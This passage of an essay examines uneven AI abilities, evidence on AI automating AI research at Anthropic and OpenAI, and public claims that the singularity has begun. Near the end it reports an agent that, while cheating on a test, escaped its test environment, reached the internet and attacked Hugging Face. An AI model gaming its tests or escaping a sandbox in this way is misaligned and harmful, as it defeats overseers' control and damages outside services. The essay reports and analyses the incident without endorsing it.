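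The common factor also seems to be weakening. On a set of four benchmarks, its share fell from 92% among models from 2023 and early 2024 to 64% once developers began releasing models that specialise in long reasoning. Krakauer treats the result as provisional because the two figures come from only eight and four models, respectively.

### From one silly mistake to no ability

The opposite mistake also comes from judging machines by what is normal in people. If a colleague couldn't count the letters in a word, you would doubt that they could do anything harder. When a chatbot miscounts letters, many people conclude that it can't really reason and that its impressive results must be some kind of trick.

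A machine's superiority at some tasks doesn't show that it is superior in general, because machines combine strengths and weaknesses in ways that people don't. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) argues that human intuitions about how an AI system's behaviour carries over from task to task are "dramatically off the mark". If so, we can infer little about the rest of a system's abilities from either a bizarre failure or a brilliant success.

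People also have strange weaknesses, but nobody concludes from these that people lack general intelligence. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route that visits every point in a small set on a map. Chollet reports that when asked for the longest route, they do worse than a simple program that always goes next to the farthest remaining point.

If a machine consistently does worse than people at even one ordinary intellectual activity, it is not ultraintelligent in Good's sense. It may still be useful, broadly capable, and superhuman at other activities. Occasional mistakes are not enough to show that a machine falls short of Good's definition. A system that gets 99.9% of its answers right will still make about a thousand mistakes in a million answers, and the silliest ones will probably attract the most attention.

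Either mistake can cause harm. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, warn that users may overestimate a model's weakest abilities because they have seen its strongest ones, and then trust it too much. Someone who instead judges a model by its weakest abilities may dismiss a real danger. Genewein and colleagues mention an AI system that found nearly a thousand security flaws in Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, and drafted repairs for them. Such a system could help an attacker even if it couldn't count letters.

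### A famous proof, freelance projects and confident guesses

The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, had been open since 1859. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he had found with the company's AI, Claude, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and the Lean community certified it the next day. Alpöge guided the approach at first, but said that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Mowshowitz, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026).

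Few results would show a higher peak of ability than this proof. A person who contributed as much to it would be one of the great mathematicians of the age, and you would expect that person to manage most ordinary office work with a little practice. But the proof is weaker evidence of reliability than of brilliance, because Lean rejects any step that doesn't follow, so a system can make any number of false starts without spoiling the result. The proof wouldn't have raised the score on Hendrycks and colleagues' scale, because GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics in 2025.

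The Remote Labor Index tests a much wider range of work. It gives AI agents freelance projects that clients once paid professionals to do, and measures how often the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), while Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%.

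A model as good as a professional would score well below 100% on this index, because two equally good freelancers doing the same project would each produce the better version about half the time. Fable's 41.3% is therefore closer to professional level than it looks. General superiority would require a score near 100%, because a machine far better than people at everything would almost always produce the better version.

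An agent can also do most parts of a project well and still score low on whole projects. If a project has ten steps and the agent gets each one right 91.5% of the time, it will get all ten right in only about 41% of projects. Some of the remaining gap may therefore come from a lack of reliability rather than a lack of skill.

A third kind of test measures how a model responds when it doesn't know the answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis takes the questions that a model fails to answer correctly and counts how often it gave a wrong answer instead of admitting that it didn't know. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra. An earlier post, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026), reports 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

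These rates measure how often a model guesses wrongly when it doesn't know the answer, not the share of all its answers that are wrong. Suppose one model knows the answers to 900 questions out of 1,000 and guesses wrongly on 59% of the rest, giving 59 wrong answers. A second model that knows only 300 answers and guesses wrongly on 11% of the rest will give 77. The first model makes fewer mistakes overall, but it is worse at recognising the limits of its knowledge. Morris and colleagues count knowing when to ask for help among the abilities that a general system needs, and the leading models differ widely in that ability.

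Superiority at one task doesn't imply superiority in general. If the Riemann proof were a sign of general superiority, the best AI agents should beat professionals at nearly all freelance projects, but they lose on more than half. A serious weakness doesn't imply general incompetence either. Claude Opus 5.5 guesses on half of the questions it can't answer, which would be alarming in an employee. Yet it completed about a fifth of the freelance projects at least as well as the professionals did, so it has abilities that people pay for.

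The figures come from different models and settings, so they don't describe any one system. A single model with the mathematical ability behind the Riemann proof, Fable's score on freelance work and Argon's tendency to avoid guessing would be more impressive than any of these results alone. Good's definition requires a single machine, and a list of the best results from several companies can make it seem as if one machine already has all of those strengths.

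### Whether the distinction is fading

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., October 2025) reported that the best agent completed only 2.5% of the index's projects to a professional standard. By November 2026 the best score was more than 40%. Deep Blue could only play chess, but today's leading models prove theorems, write software and take on freelance work without being rebuilt for each job. If the list of superhuman domains keeps growing, it may eventually include nearly everything, and the difference between narrow and general superiority would no longer matter.

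Some evidence suggests that individual models' abilities are also becoming more even. The 2026 paper by Morris and colleagues measures how many standard deviations a model's results lie above or below the human average, and how widely those results are spread. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 1.99 standard deviations above the human average on a mathematics competition and 1.02 below it on a visual reasoning test. Gemini 3 Pro scored above average on both, by 2.29 and 0.47. The spread fell from 1.50 to 0.91 because the newer model improved more on the visual reasoning test, where the older one was weak.

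This example has only two tasks and is meant to illustrate the method. The competition also has only 15 questions, so even a perfect score would be just 2.5 standard deviations above the average used. Gemini 3 Pro already scored 14.25, so it could hardly have scored higher, however good at mathematics it was. A measure like this can show that weak areas are catching up, but it can also make a profile look smoother just because the test is too easy to measure the strongest abilities.

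The growing list has a similar problem. People add a domain when a machine does something remarkable in it, and many recent additions come from mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answer. A claim of general superiority depends most on the domains still missing from the list. Nobody knows how many there are, so we can't work out from the list's length what share is left.

The number of domains in which a machine is superhuman can be a misleading measure of its general superiority. Suppose there are 100 domains and a typical project draws on five chosen at random. A machine that is superhuman in 50 domains will be superhuman in all five for only about 3% of projects. With 90 domains, the figure is 58%. A machine could therefore be superhuman in half the domains for years while people remained better at some part of almost every project, and then pull ahead quite suddenly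 as the last gaps closed. Real projects are less demanding, since a great strength in one area can make up for a weakness in another, but the last few gaps could still matter far more than the first few successes.

The contrast between narrow and general machines has faded because one model can now do many kinds of work. Narrow and general superiority are still distinct, since a general system may be better than the best humans in only some domains. Morris and colleagues expect this unevenness to last, though they allow that a sufficiently advanced system might find its own weaknesses and correct them through training. They also argue that very uneven systems could transform parts of society long before their weakest abilities reach the human level, if their strengths are in the right areas, and AI research may be one of those areas.

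## Whether superiority at AI research alone would be enough

Good's ultraintelligent machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, but his argument uses only its ability to design machines. A system that is superhuman at AI research but mediocre at everything else, such as writing novels or giving legal advice, might therefore start an intelligence explosion. In his 1958 lecture, Good required only a machine "good enough" to design a better one.

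Chalmers's version of the argument distinguishes two capacities, G and H. If G is skill at AI research, that skill alone is enough for an explosion in G. General superiority would also require every other ability to rise.

An intelligence explosion would be easier if it required superiority only at AI research, but how much easier depends on how narrow AI research is. Chess is narrow because a program can play it superbly without any information about the world beyond the board. If AI research draws on many abilities, a machine that could do all of it might have to be fairly general anyway.

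### The parts of AI research

*When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into two jobs. Research engineers write the code for experiments, fix bugs and keep training runs from crashing. Research scientists think of hypotheses, design experiments, interpret unexpected results and decide which ideas get compute. The jobs overlap in practice, but the division roughly matches how soon people can tell whether they have done the work well.

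| Part of the work | Example | How people find out whether it went well |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing questions | Deciding whether to work on memory or on cheaper training | Often months later, and they may never learn what the other option would have achieved |
| Designing experiments | Finding a small test that predicts how a large model will behave | When somebody trains the large model |
| Writing code | Making a training program run faster | Within minutes, by testing and timing it |
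| Running training | Noticing that a run has gone wrong | Usually within hours or days |
| Judging results | Deciding whether an improvement is real or a fluke | By repeating the experiment, if there is enough compute |

Of the tasks in AI research, writing code and running training are the closest to narrow skills. Choosing research questions is the furthest from a narrow skill, since it involves guessing what future chips will allow, which published results to trust and when to give up on an idea. AI companies also have to raise money, hire people and buy chips, but people could keep doing this while a machine did the research.

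### Why checkable work is easier to learn

Developers can train a model on a task by having it make many attempts, scoring each one automatically, and adjusting the model so that successful approaches become more likely. For example, if a model tries a thousand ways to speed up a program and ten work, a computer can quickly find those ten, and the model learns from them.

Clark's *Automating AI Research* (May 2026) gives the example of kernels, the pieces of code that adapt an operation such as matrix multiplication to a particular chip. Writing them is one of the harder jobs in AI development, but it suits this kind of training unusually well because a program can easily check the result.

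Suppose a model is being trained to choose between two research programmes. To find out which is better, a company would have to run both. That might take months and a large share of its chips, and it would give the model only one example to learn from. The company could ask experts instead, but they are expensive and often disagree. A model that learns from their opinions also learns to choose the programme experts like, which isn't always the better one.

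So the difference is largely in cost and delay. More research could be checked if experiments were cheaper, and better AI might make them cheaper.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives an example of how fast models can improve at a task when the results are easy to check. The company gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the program as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the program about three times as fast on average, and by April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it four times as fast.

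### What Anthropic and OpenAI measure

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work that Claude led. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may be too generous, but a constant bias would not explain such a large rise. Anthropic plans to have outside evaluators monitor figures like this one.

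The figure doesn't show how much faster research has become. If people did as much as before and Claude added work until its share reached 26%, total output would rise by about 35%. This is much too little to explain METR's estimate that the pace of progress at Anthropic has doubled, so most of the gain must come from elsewhere, probably from AI helping with work that people still lead.

METR spent eleven weeks at Anthropic and interviewed about fifteen employees. According to a summary by Globaia, METR found that the speed-up comes mainly from AI that assists researchers. AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, though researchers describe "signs of life".

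*Research acceleration* (September 2026) divides the research work done by OpenAI's agents into six phases: deciding, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small share of the text they produced. This could be because agents plan badly or because researchers prefer to do the planning themselves. A plan is also much shorter than the code that carries it out, so planning would be a small share of the text in any case.

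OpenAI also used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. Success rates generally rose between January and July, but someone had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

A follow-up from November 2026, *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, covers work that agents finish unaided. In October they completed an estimated 46% of the tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to run finished models for users.

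These percentages cover only the tasks that researchers chose to hand over. If researchers keep the tasks they expect an agent to fail, agents will look more capable than they are. The figures will also understate progress if researchers hand over harder tasks as agents improve. The doubling since March is therefore good evidence of improvement, but 46% is not the share of OpenAI's research that agents could do.

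The low score for serving models doesn't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgement, because a computer can test such code, yet agents fail at it three times out of four. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes these tasks as complex. Anthropic's speed test involves one small program, whereas code that serves a model to millions of users has to work with many chips and other systems at once. Ease of checking probably helps a great deal, but it doesn't make every task easy.

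### Well-defined problems and research taste

AI agents can already do more than write code when they are given a clear goal. In one Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. They tried to close the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and what the strong model achieves when it learns from correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in a week. The agents closed 97% in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of compute.

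The AI systems proposed hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another, so designing experiments is within AI's reach. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models.

According to Anthropic, people are still better at research taste, which includes choosing problems that matter, knowing which results to trust and recognising dead ends. The company tested a small part of this using 129 moments from real research sessions when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. Anthropic's best model won 51% of the time in November 2025 and 64% in April 2026.

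Anthropic picked moments when the researcher had chosen badly, so Claude's 64% win rate doesn't mean that it has better judgement than the company's researchers. The rise from 51% is more informative, although part of it could be chance, given that there were 129 cases. The test also covers only single steps in an investigation. These are easier to check than the choice of a whole project, because researchers soon find out whether a step helped but may not know a project's value for months.

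### What researchers expect

Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. Seventeen described a similar path, in which AI first speeds up researchers' work, then handles parts of projects under human direction, and finally runs whole research cycles by itself. One said that a model that is really good at coding "is almost already very good at ML [machine learning] R&D". On this view, AI research is mostly an extension of programming and therefore fairly narrow.

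The interviewees disagreed much more about what would happen after that. Academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see unreleased systems that academics don't, but their employers have bet heavily on automation, so neither group's view is clearly more reliable.

Twenty of the 25 participants counted automated AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI. The participants may not be representative of AI researchers in general. Field and colleagues found some of the 182 people they invited by searching for papers on recursive self-improvement and intelligence explosions, and most of those invited did not take part.

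Participants in the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe were also divided. Those with strong views expected either rapid progress towards a high degree of automation or slower progress that levels off much earlier. Toner and colleagues warn that new data may not settle the disagreement, because the two groups make different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, a 52-fold speed-up of a training program will impress someone who thinks progress comes from thousands of small improvements, but someone who thinks it comes from a few deep ideas may regard it as just a better tool, like a spreadsheet that replaces paper.

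Clark, who works at Anthropic, belongs to the first group. In May 2026 he estimated a 60% or greater chance that AI would be able to build its own successor with no human involvement by the end of 2028. He didn't think AI could yet invent radical new ideas, but argued that it may not need to. In his account, most progress comes from making a system larger, seeing what breaks, fixing it and repeating, while ideas on the scale of the transformer arrive years apart.

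Clark acknowledges that his evidence is stronger for engineering than for research. Even some well-defined work was still difficult for AI that spring. On PostTrainBench, a test in which AI agents improve small language models through further training, the best agents scored 25 to 28%, compared with 51% for versions that human experts had trained. He also took the scarcity of creative breakthroughs by AI as a weak sign against his forecast. The proofs of famous conjectures since then have weakened that doubt for mathematics, where a computer can check the answer.

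The weak point in Clark's argument is that it relies on how often radical ideas occur, not how much they contribute. Radical ideas could take up 1% of researchers' time and still account for a large share of long-run progress, especially if small improvements to an existing design eventually run out. Incremental work could improve AI a great deal before that happened, but nobody knows how much.

A more sceptical post, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, reports that leading agents perform poorly on research problems with no fixed goal, but leaves open whether this will delay progress. It adds that people may not recognise a bottleneck until they reach it. For example, few saw the importance of good practice environments for reinforcement learning until these became useful for training. AI may also help to remove such bottlenecks. One participant in the 2025 workshop had used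 his company's AI tools to produce about a thousand practice environments, far more than he could have made himself.

### If people still chose the experiments

An AI system might do everything in AI research better than people except choose which experiments to run. If that choice takes up 5% of researchers' time today and AI does the other 95% almost instantly, researchers can spend all their time choosing, and research output can rise at most twentyfold.

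Kwa applies the same reasoning to code. If engineers spend half their time on other work, and that work is a strict bottleneck, faster coding can at most double their output. Yet Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Either the other work was not a strict bottleneck, or much of the extra code was worth less than the code people used to write. Anthropic says the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

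AI progress depends on compute for experiments and for the largest training runs as well as on research output, so twenty times the research output would not make progress twenty times as fast. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may have to make Anthropic's researchers about ten times as fast to double the overall pace of progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* puts the required speedup at about five times, and says an earlier estimate by Anthropic implies about forty.

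This wide range shows how little anyone knows about the value of research labour on its own. In Cotra's simplest model, researchers and compute for experiments are about equally important. A twentyfold increase in labour would then make software improve about 4.5 times as fast and overall progress about three times as fast at first. The pace would fall as ideas got harder to find, because the number of people choosing experiments would hardly grow. The system would cause a large burst of progress, but not a self-sustaining explosion.

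The outcome could be different if the company stopped waiting for people to choose experiments and let the machine choose them, even though it chooses less well. Suppose experts' ideas work one time in five and the machine's work one time in fifty. The machine then needs ten times as many experiments for each success. This hardly matters when the experiments are small changes to a program. But if each experiment uses a tenth of the company's chips for a week, the experts' five experiments take one week and the machine's fifty take five weeks.

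Good research taste is therefore partly a way of saving compute. If experiments needed little enough compute, the company could do without good taste, AI would supply nearly all the research labour, and an explosion would be possible at the returns to research (r) that GovAI reports.

The system would not be superior in general, since people would still be better at choosing experiments. But its successors need not share this weakness. The people who designed Deep Blue could not have beaten Kasparov at chess themselves. Similarly, a system with poor judgement might build one with good judgement, provided it or the people directing it could tell which candidate systems were better.

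### If AI improved only where it could check its work

If a system matched the best human researchers at every part of AI research, including choosing questions, but each new version improved only at tasks with checkable answers, its judgement would stay at the level of those researchers.

An explosion would be easier to start in this case, because people would no longer limit the pace. Efficiency is easy to check, so the system could keep improving it and run more copies of itself on the same chips. Together, the copies could consider more research questions with the same quality of judgement. Acceleration would depend on the returns to research and on compute for experiments, but it would not require better judgement in each round.

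The process could also stall if the tests were flawed. Each version might get better at passing them without getting better at research, and a system whose judgement never improved might not detect the problem.

If the tests were sound, many rounds might produce a machine that far surpassed everyone at mathematics, programming and chip design but was no better than before at negotiating a treaty or judging a novel. That would still be an intelligence explosion, since AI systems that improve AI systems would have made capability grow rapidly. But the machine would not be ultraintelligent in Good's sense, because its superiority would not be general.

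General superiority might come later. A research idea is easier to judge once somebody has tried it, so developers could record the system's predictions, wait for the results and train the next version on them. Faster experiments would shorten the wait. But it would still take twenty years to find out whether a treaty lasts that long, however many chips the developers had, so machines might overtake people last in abilities like predicting whether a treaty will hold.

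## Public claims that the singularity is near or has begun

People who talk publicly about the singularity seldom ask whether an explosion in AI research would also produce a machine that can judge a treaty, and many don't explain what they mean by "singularity". Thorstad credits Vinge's 1993 essay and Kurzweil's 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* with bringing the idea to the public. In the book, Kurzweil predicted human-level AI around 2029 and the singularity in 2045. He published a sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, in 2024.

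Two organisations also used the word in their names. Yudkowsky helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000. In 2008, Kurzweil and the entrepreneur Peter Diamandis founded Singularity University, which runs courses on new technology. When the university took over the institute's annual conference in 2012, the institute agreed to change its name so that people wouldn't confuse the two. It became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in January 2013.

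The new name therefore doesn't show that the institute had changed its mind about the idea. But Yudkowsky told the science journalist John Horgan that "singularity" had become a "suitcase word" with too many incompatible meanings packed into it, and that he had stopped using it.

### The comparison with religious prophecy

Horgan's *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins* introduces Yudkowsky as a smart person who believes something preposterous. The other example is Francis Collins, a geneticist who believes that Jesus rose from the dead. Horgan had earlier called the singularity an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy that distracts people from climate change, war and inequality. The likeness to religion is easy to see in Kurzweil's version, which sets a date for a transformation that is meant to make people far greater.

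Yudkowsky replied that nobody can forecast facts by psychoanalysing the people who believe in them. Some people would long for an escape whether or not AI can improve itself, so their longing is not evidence. A belief in goblins in the closet may be childish, but the way to test it is to open the closet. Nobody can yet test claims about superintelligence directly, so he suggests looking for indirect signs. For example, if people could not improve a machine beyond their own level, chess programs should have stopped benefiting from further investment when they reached human level, but they continued to improve.

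He is right that motives don't settle the question, but the comparison with prophecy raises another problem that his reply doesn't remove. Believers can keep believing a prophecy after its date has passed by reinterpreting it, and the same can happen with any forecast whose author never said what would count as failure. Yudkowsky's own version avoids this problem better than most. In his account, either each improvement leads to larger ones or the process fizzles, and an experiment could in principle show which is right.

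### Four questions

Thorstad, following the computer scientist Amnon Eden and colleagues, expects three things of a singularity hypothesis. It should name a quantity, claim that the quantity will grow at an accelerating rate, and claim that this growth will lead to a discontinuity in human history. Few public claims do all of this. It helps to ask four questions about them:

1. Which sense of "singularity" does the speaker mean?
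2. What quantity is growing?
3. Does the evidence concern a few tasks or nearly all of them?
4. What observation would show that the claim is false?

In *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, Brock (2026) argues that nobody has shown that intelligence comes in amounts. He cites the psychologist Edwin Boring, who wrote in 1923 that intelligence is what the tests test, and a later collection of some 70 expert definitions. This is a reasonable objection to phrases such as "1000x smarter", which Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, used in November 2026 without giving a unit. The objection is weaker against claims about something measurable, such as how long AI companies take to double the efficiency of their software.

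### Altman's gentle singularity

*The Gentle Singularity*, an essay published in June 2025 by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, begins, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." Vinge used the event horizon as an image for the limit of foresight, but Altman goes on to forecast the 2030s, when he expects people will still love their families and swim in lakes. He also describes progress as "one smooth curve", which is closer to Kurzweil's view. Fortune (2025) took the event horizon to be the point at which AI begins to improve itself. Parts of the essay fit each of these readings, and Altman doesn't choose between them.

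Some of what he wrote has held up well. His forecast that 2026 would bring systems that "can figure out novel insights" could have failed, but the proof of the Riemann hypothesis clearly meets it. He also called the use of AI to build better AI a "larval version of recursive self-improvement", and noted that this isn't the same as an AI rewriting its own code with no human help. That description was accurate in 2025 if "recursive self-improvement" is used in Ord's broad sense. He wrote only that robots that do real-world tasks "may" arrive in 2027.

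The essay offers much weaker evidence that progress was already speeding up. Altman reports hearing from scientists that AI had made them two or three times as productive, but this is an impression, not a measurement. He also says that the rate of progress would be very different if AI let people do a decade of research in a year, which is true but doesn't show that AI would make this possible. METR's later estimate of the pace at Anthropic is much better evidence of acceleration than anything in the essay.

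He also writes that ChatGPT is "in some big sense" more powerful than any human who has ever lived, because hundreds of millions of people rely on it. This standard measures how many people a system reaches, and a popular search engine already met it twenty years ago.

Altman's central claim is too vague to test. He says the singularity happens "bit by bit", and that the curve always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. If so, it looked the same in 1990, and its appearance can't be evidence that a takeoff has started. He also expects the 2030s to be much the same in the most important ways and wildly different in other very important ways, which could describe almost any decade.

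In July 2026 Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity", and "This is the moment." Calling it a "moment" is hard to reconcile with a gradual process, although it would be unfair to read a spoken remark too closely. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, suggests that an incident from the previous week gives the claim some support. While trying to cheat on a test, an agent running on two OpenAI models had broken out of a closed test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models.

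Brian Jackson, an industry analyst quoted in the same article, replied that the agent was still pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI was able to shut it down. In his view, a singularity would require AI that sets its own goals and can sustain itself, which is another, demanding sense of the word. The incident is worrying evidence about how well companies control their systems, but weak evidence of acceleration. Software can spread further than its author intended without any intelligence, as a student's computer worm did in 1988.

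Reporters add to the confusion. In February 2026, a Fortune article described Kurzweil's singularity as the moment when human and artificial intelligence merge. In July, Quiroz-Gutierrez described it in the same magazine as an unmistakable break after which nobody can predict progress. Kurzweil has explicitly denied that there would be such a break, and the idea that progress becomes unpredictable comes from Vinge.

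### Musk's many beginnings

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, declared in early 2026 that the singularity had begun and called 2026 "the year of the Singularity" (Electrek, 2026). On Diamandis's podcast in January, he compared the singularity to an event horizon, a point of no return, and said that AI was growing exponentially through better algorithms, chips and data (LaPresse, 2026).

So Musk has given at least a rough definition, although the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus complained that summer that none of the chief executives had. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, Marcus disputes the point about no return. He argues that people could still switch the machines off and fail to do so mainly out of greed. Someone who thinks competition makes stopping impossible in practice would disagree. Musk's claim could be tested if he said whether he meant that people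 are unable to switch the machines off or that competition keeps them from doing so.

Exponential growth doesn't establish much either. Thorstad points out that something growing exponentially at 2% a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold. Even something that doubles every two years takes twenty years. Musk would have to say what is growing and how fast.

On 31 January, Musk described Moltbook, a new social network for AI agents, as "Just the very early stages of the singularity". The agents had posted about automating phones and complained about their owners. Musk added that humanity uses much less than a billionth of the Sun's power. This is correct, since the true figure is around one part in twenty trillion. It shows how much energy is left to use, but it isn't evidence of whether AI is speeding up.

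Ma (2026), in *Elon Musk warns a new social network where AI agents talk to one another...*, notes that people may have written some of Moltbook's most sensational posts, or prompted the bots to write them. Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, thought the site resembled a "toddler version" of the early stages of a science fiction takeoff, but he was surer that it was a computer security nightmare. Even if every post was genuine, agents that discuss improving themselves aren't necessarily doing so.

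Musk made two more announcements on 22 November, two days after the release of the Riemann proof. *Welcome to the Singularity* (srmanuel, 2026), a forum post that relays a news report, quotes both. In one, Musk wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about a claimed 25-fold safety improvement in Tesla's driving software. If the figure is right, far fewer people will die on the roads, but driving is one skill, and improving it does not make the software better at designing cars or AI.

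In the other, he wrote, "Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived." This is the most testable claim he made all year, and by the usual definition it is false. Even the best AI agents lose to professionals on more than half of freelance projects. Marcus had tried a similar test in the summer, and by his count AI could do no more than two of ten tasks that a machine as good as the best humans should manage. The autumn's proofs may have raised that number, but they all concern the same kind of work.

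Wang reacted to the same proof on the same day, but concluded that superintelligence is arriving soon and that people's response over the next year will matter greatly (Giella, 2026, *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*). Since the two AI company leaders saw the same result and disagreed about whether superintelligence is already here, they are probably using the word differently.

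Musk's statements don't strictly contradict one another, because a singularity that lasts for years could account for both the beginning he described in January and the welcome he gave in November. But he hasn't said what would count as evidence against his claim. In 2024 he predicted artificial general intelligence by 2025, and when 2025 ended without it, he moved the date to 2026. His record is a good reason to give his forecasts little weight, but it can't show that the latest one is false.

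### Six days in November

In *We Are Already Entering the Singularity*, Bauschard (2026) proposes that the beginning might look like six days in late November. Besides the Riemann proof and Wang's warning, he lists proofs by Anthropic and OpenAI, posted five hours apart, that settled a 47-year-old question about the difficulty of algebraic problems. He also lists a quantum theory of gravity proposed by a physicist working with GPT-6 Astra, and a historian's use of AI to identify, in 22 minutes, the likely artist of an anonymous sketchbook from 1808.

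Bauschard says that AI is producing new knowledge, some of which goes into building better AI, and he defines the singularity as this loop. Altman never defines the word in his essay. Bauschard writes that the loop "is what the word Singularity was always about", which is historically wrong, since Ulam's sentence doesn't mention machines and Kurzweil's curve begins with living cells. But his definition is clear and close to Ord's broad sense of recursive self-improvement, and it makes his claim possible to check.

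The six days are excellent evidence for the first half of it but poor evidence for the second, because neither a theorem about prime numbers nor an artist's name helps anyone train a model. Bauschard has a better example from October, when OpenAI proved that the exponent of matrix multiplication is at most 9/4, down from the previous record of about 2.37. For very large matrices, doubling the size now multiplies the work by about 4.8 instead of 5.2.

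Training a model consists largely of matrix multiplication, so a lower exponent could feed back into AI by reducing the computation that training requires, but only if somebody also finds a practical method. The exponent describes only how the amount of computation grows as matrices get extremely large. The methods behind earlier records required so much extra computation at ordinary sizes that nobody used them.

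Better evidence for the loop comes from AI companies' own research, including the growing share that Claude leads at Anthropic. Most of that evidence predates the week Bauschard cites, and his conclusion is more defensible than his argument from that week's events. The conclusion could also be shown to be false if companies used AI's discoveries and their progress didn't speed up.

He calls the three months between Claude's partial result on the Riemann hypothesis in August and the full proof "the real headline", but two results on one problem can't establish a trend. He also cites Yudkowsky's remark that, for decades, people had named this problem more than any other as the warning sign of dangerously capable AI. A sign chosen in advance is better evidence than one picked afterwards, but this one was a sign of what AI can do, and a machine could reach that level without any feedback loop.

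VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026) covers a slightly longer period and is less clear. It states in a single sentence that "We are not yet in a post-human Singularity" and that "the threshold has clearly been crossed", without naming the threshold. The article also makes a narrower claim, that AI models combined with programs that check proofs have changed the pace of discovery, and the evidence for this in mathematics is very strong.

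The physics on the same list is less settled, and physicists are still arguing about the quantum gravity proposal. The physicist Nathaniel Craig, who worked with Astra on a mathematical definition of the Standard Model of particle physics, calls the result "far more an answer in principle than an answer in practice". A proof checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from its assumptions, but only experiments can test whether those assumptions are true of the physical world.

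### How "intelligence explosion" came to mean less

Yudkowsky stopped using "singularity" but kept Good's term, "intelligence explosion", for the process he cared about. That term is now used more loosely too. GovAI applies it to years of AI progress compressed into months or less. Three years of progress in six months would qualify, even if the pace then returned to normal. The definition doesn't require a vertical asymptote or a machine that far surpasses everyone at everything, although GovAI warns that such a process might produce superintelligence.

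It is unclear how much acceleration would be enough to count as an intelligence explosion. If the doubled pace that METR estimates at Anthropic lasted, two years of progress would fit into twelve months. Someone could call that years compressed into months and announce that the explosion has begun. That is surely not what the paper means, since it describes a radical acceleration.

*Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) reports that in an earlier survey, from 2023, 53% of the machine learning researchers who responded thought an intelligence explosion was at least 50% likely. The survey described a feedback loop that makes technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. This is more demanding than GovAI's scenario because it concerns technology in general rather than AI. A researcher could accept GovAI's scenario but reject this one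 if they expected AI to improve ten times as fast while clinical trials kept medicine near its present pace.

Hastings-Woodhouse first treats "intelligence explosion", "singularity" and "fast takeoff" as names for machines surpassing human intelligence. Later in the article, she writes that an explosion also involves a definite trigger and very rapid growth.

The economist and blogger Noah Smith has used the term even more loosely. In July 2026 he wrote on Noahpinion that "not much has changed since we entered the intelligence explosion". Yet when he introduced Naam's article in September, he was agnostic about whether one would ever happen. The two statements are consistent only if the July one means little more than that AI is improving quickly.

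Narayanan distinguishes delegating a task to AI from automating it, and automating tasks from automating a whole process. He adds that an automated process may not bring faster progress, that faster progress may not be recursive self-improvement, and that recursive self-improvement may not lead to an explosion. He cites the precedent of software, where many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but ship products only moderately faster. He thinks it is still unclear whether users are better off.

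### Whether the loose use does harm

The September paper contains the sentence "Once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". Stan (2026) used the last part as the headline of a news report, *The window for action may close*. The warning is plausible if AI escapes human control within months, but much less plausible if AI only progresses three times as fast as before, because governments would still have time to act. Since "intelligence explosion" is used loosely enough to cover both cases, readers who see good evidence of a modest speed-up may assume that it supports the warning equally well.

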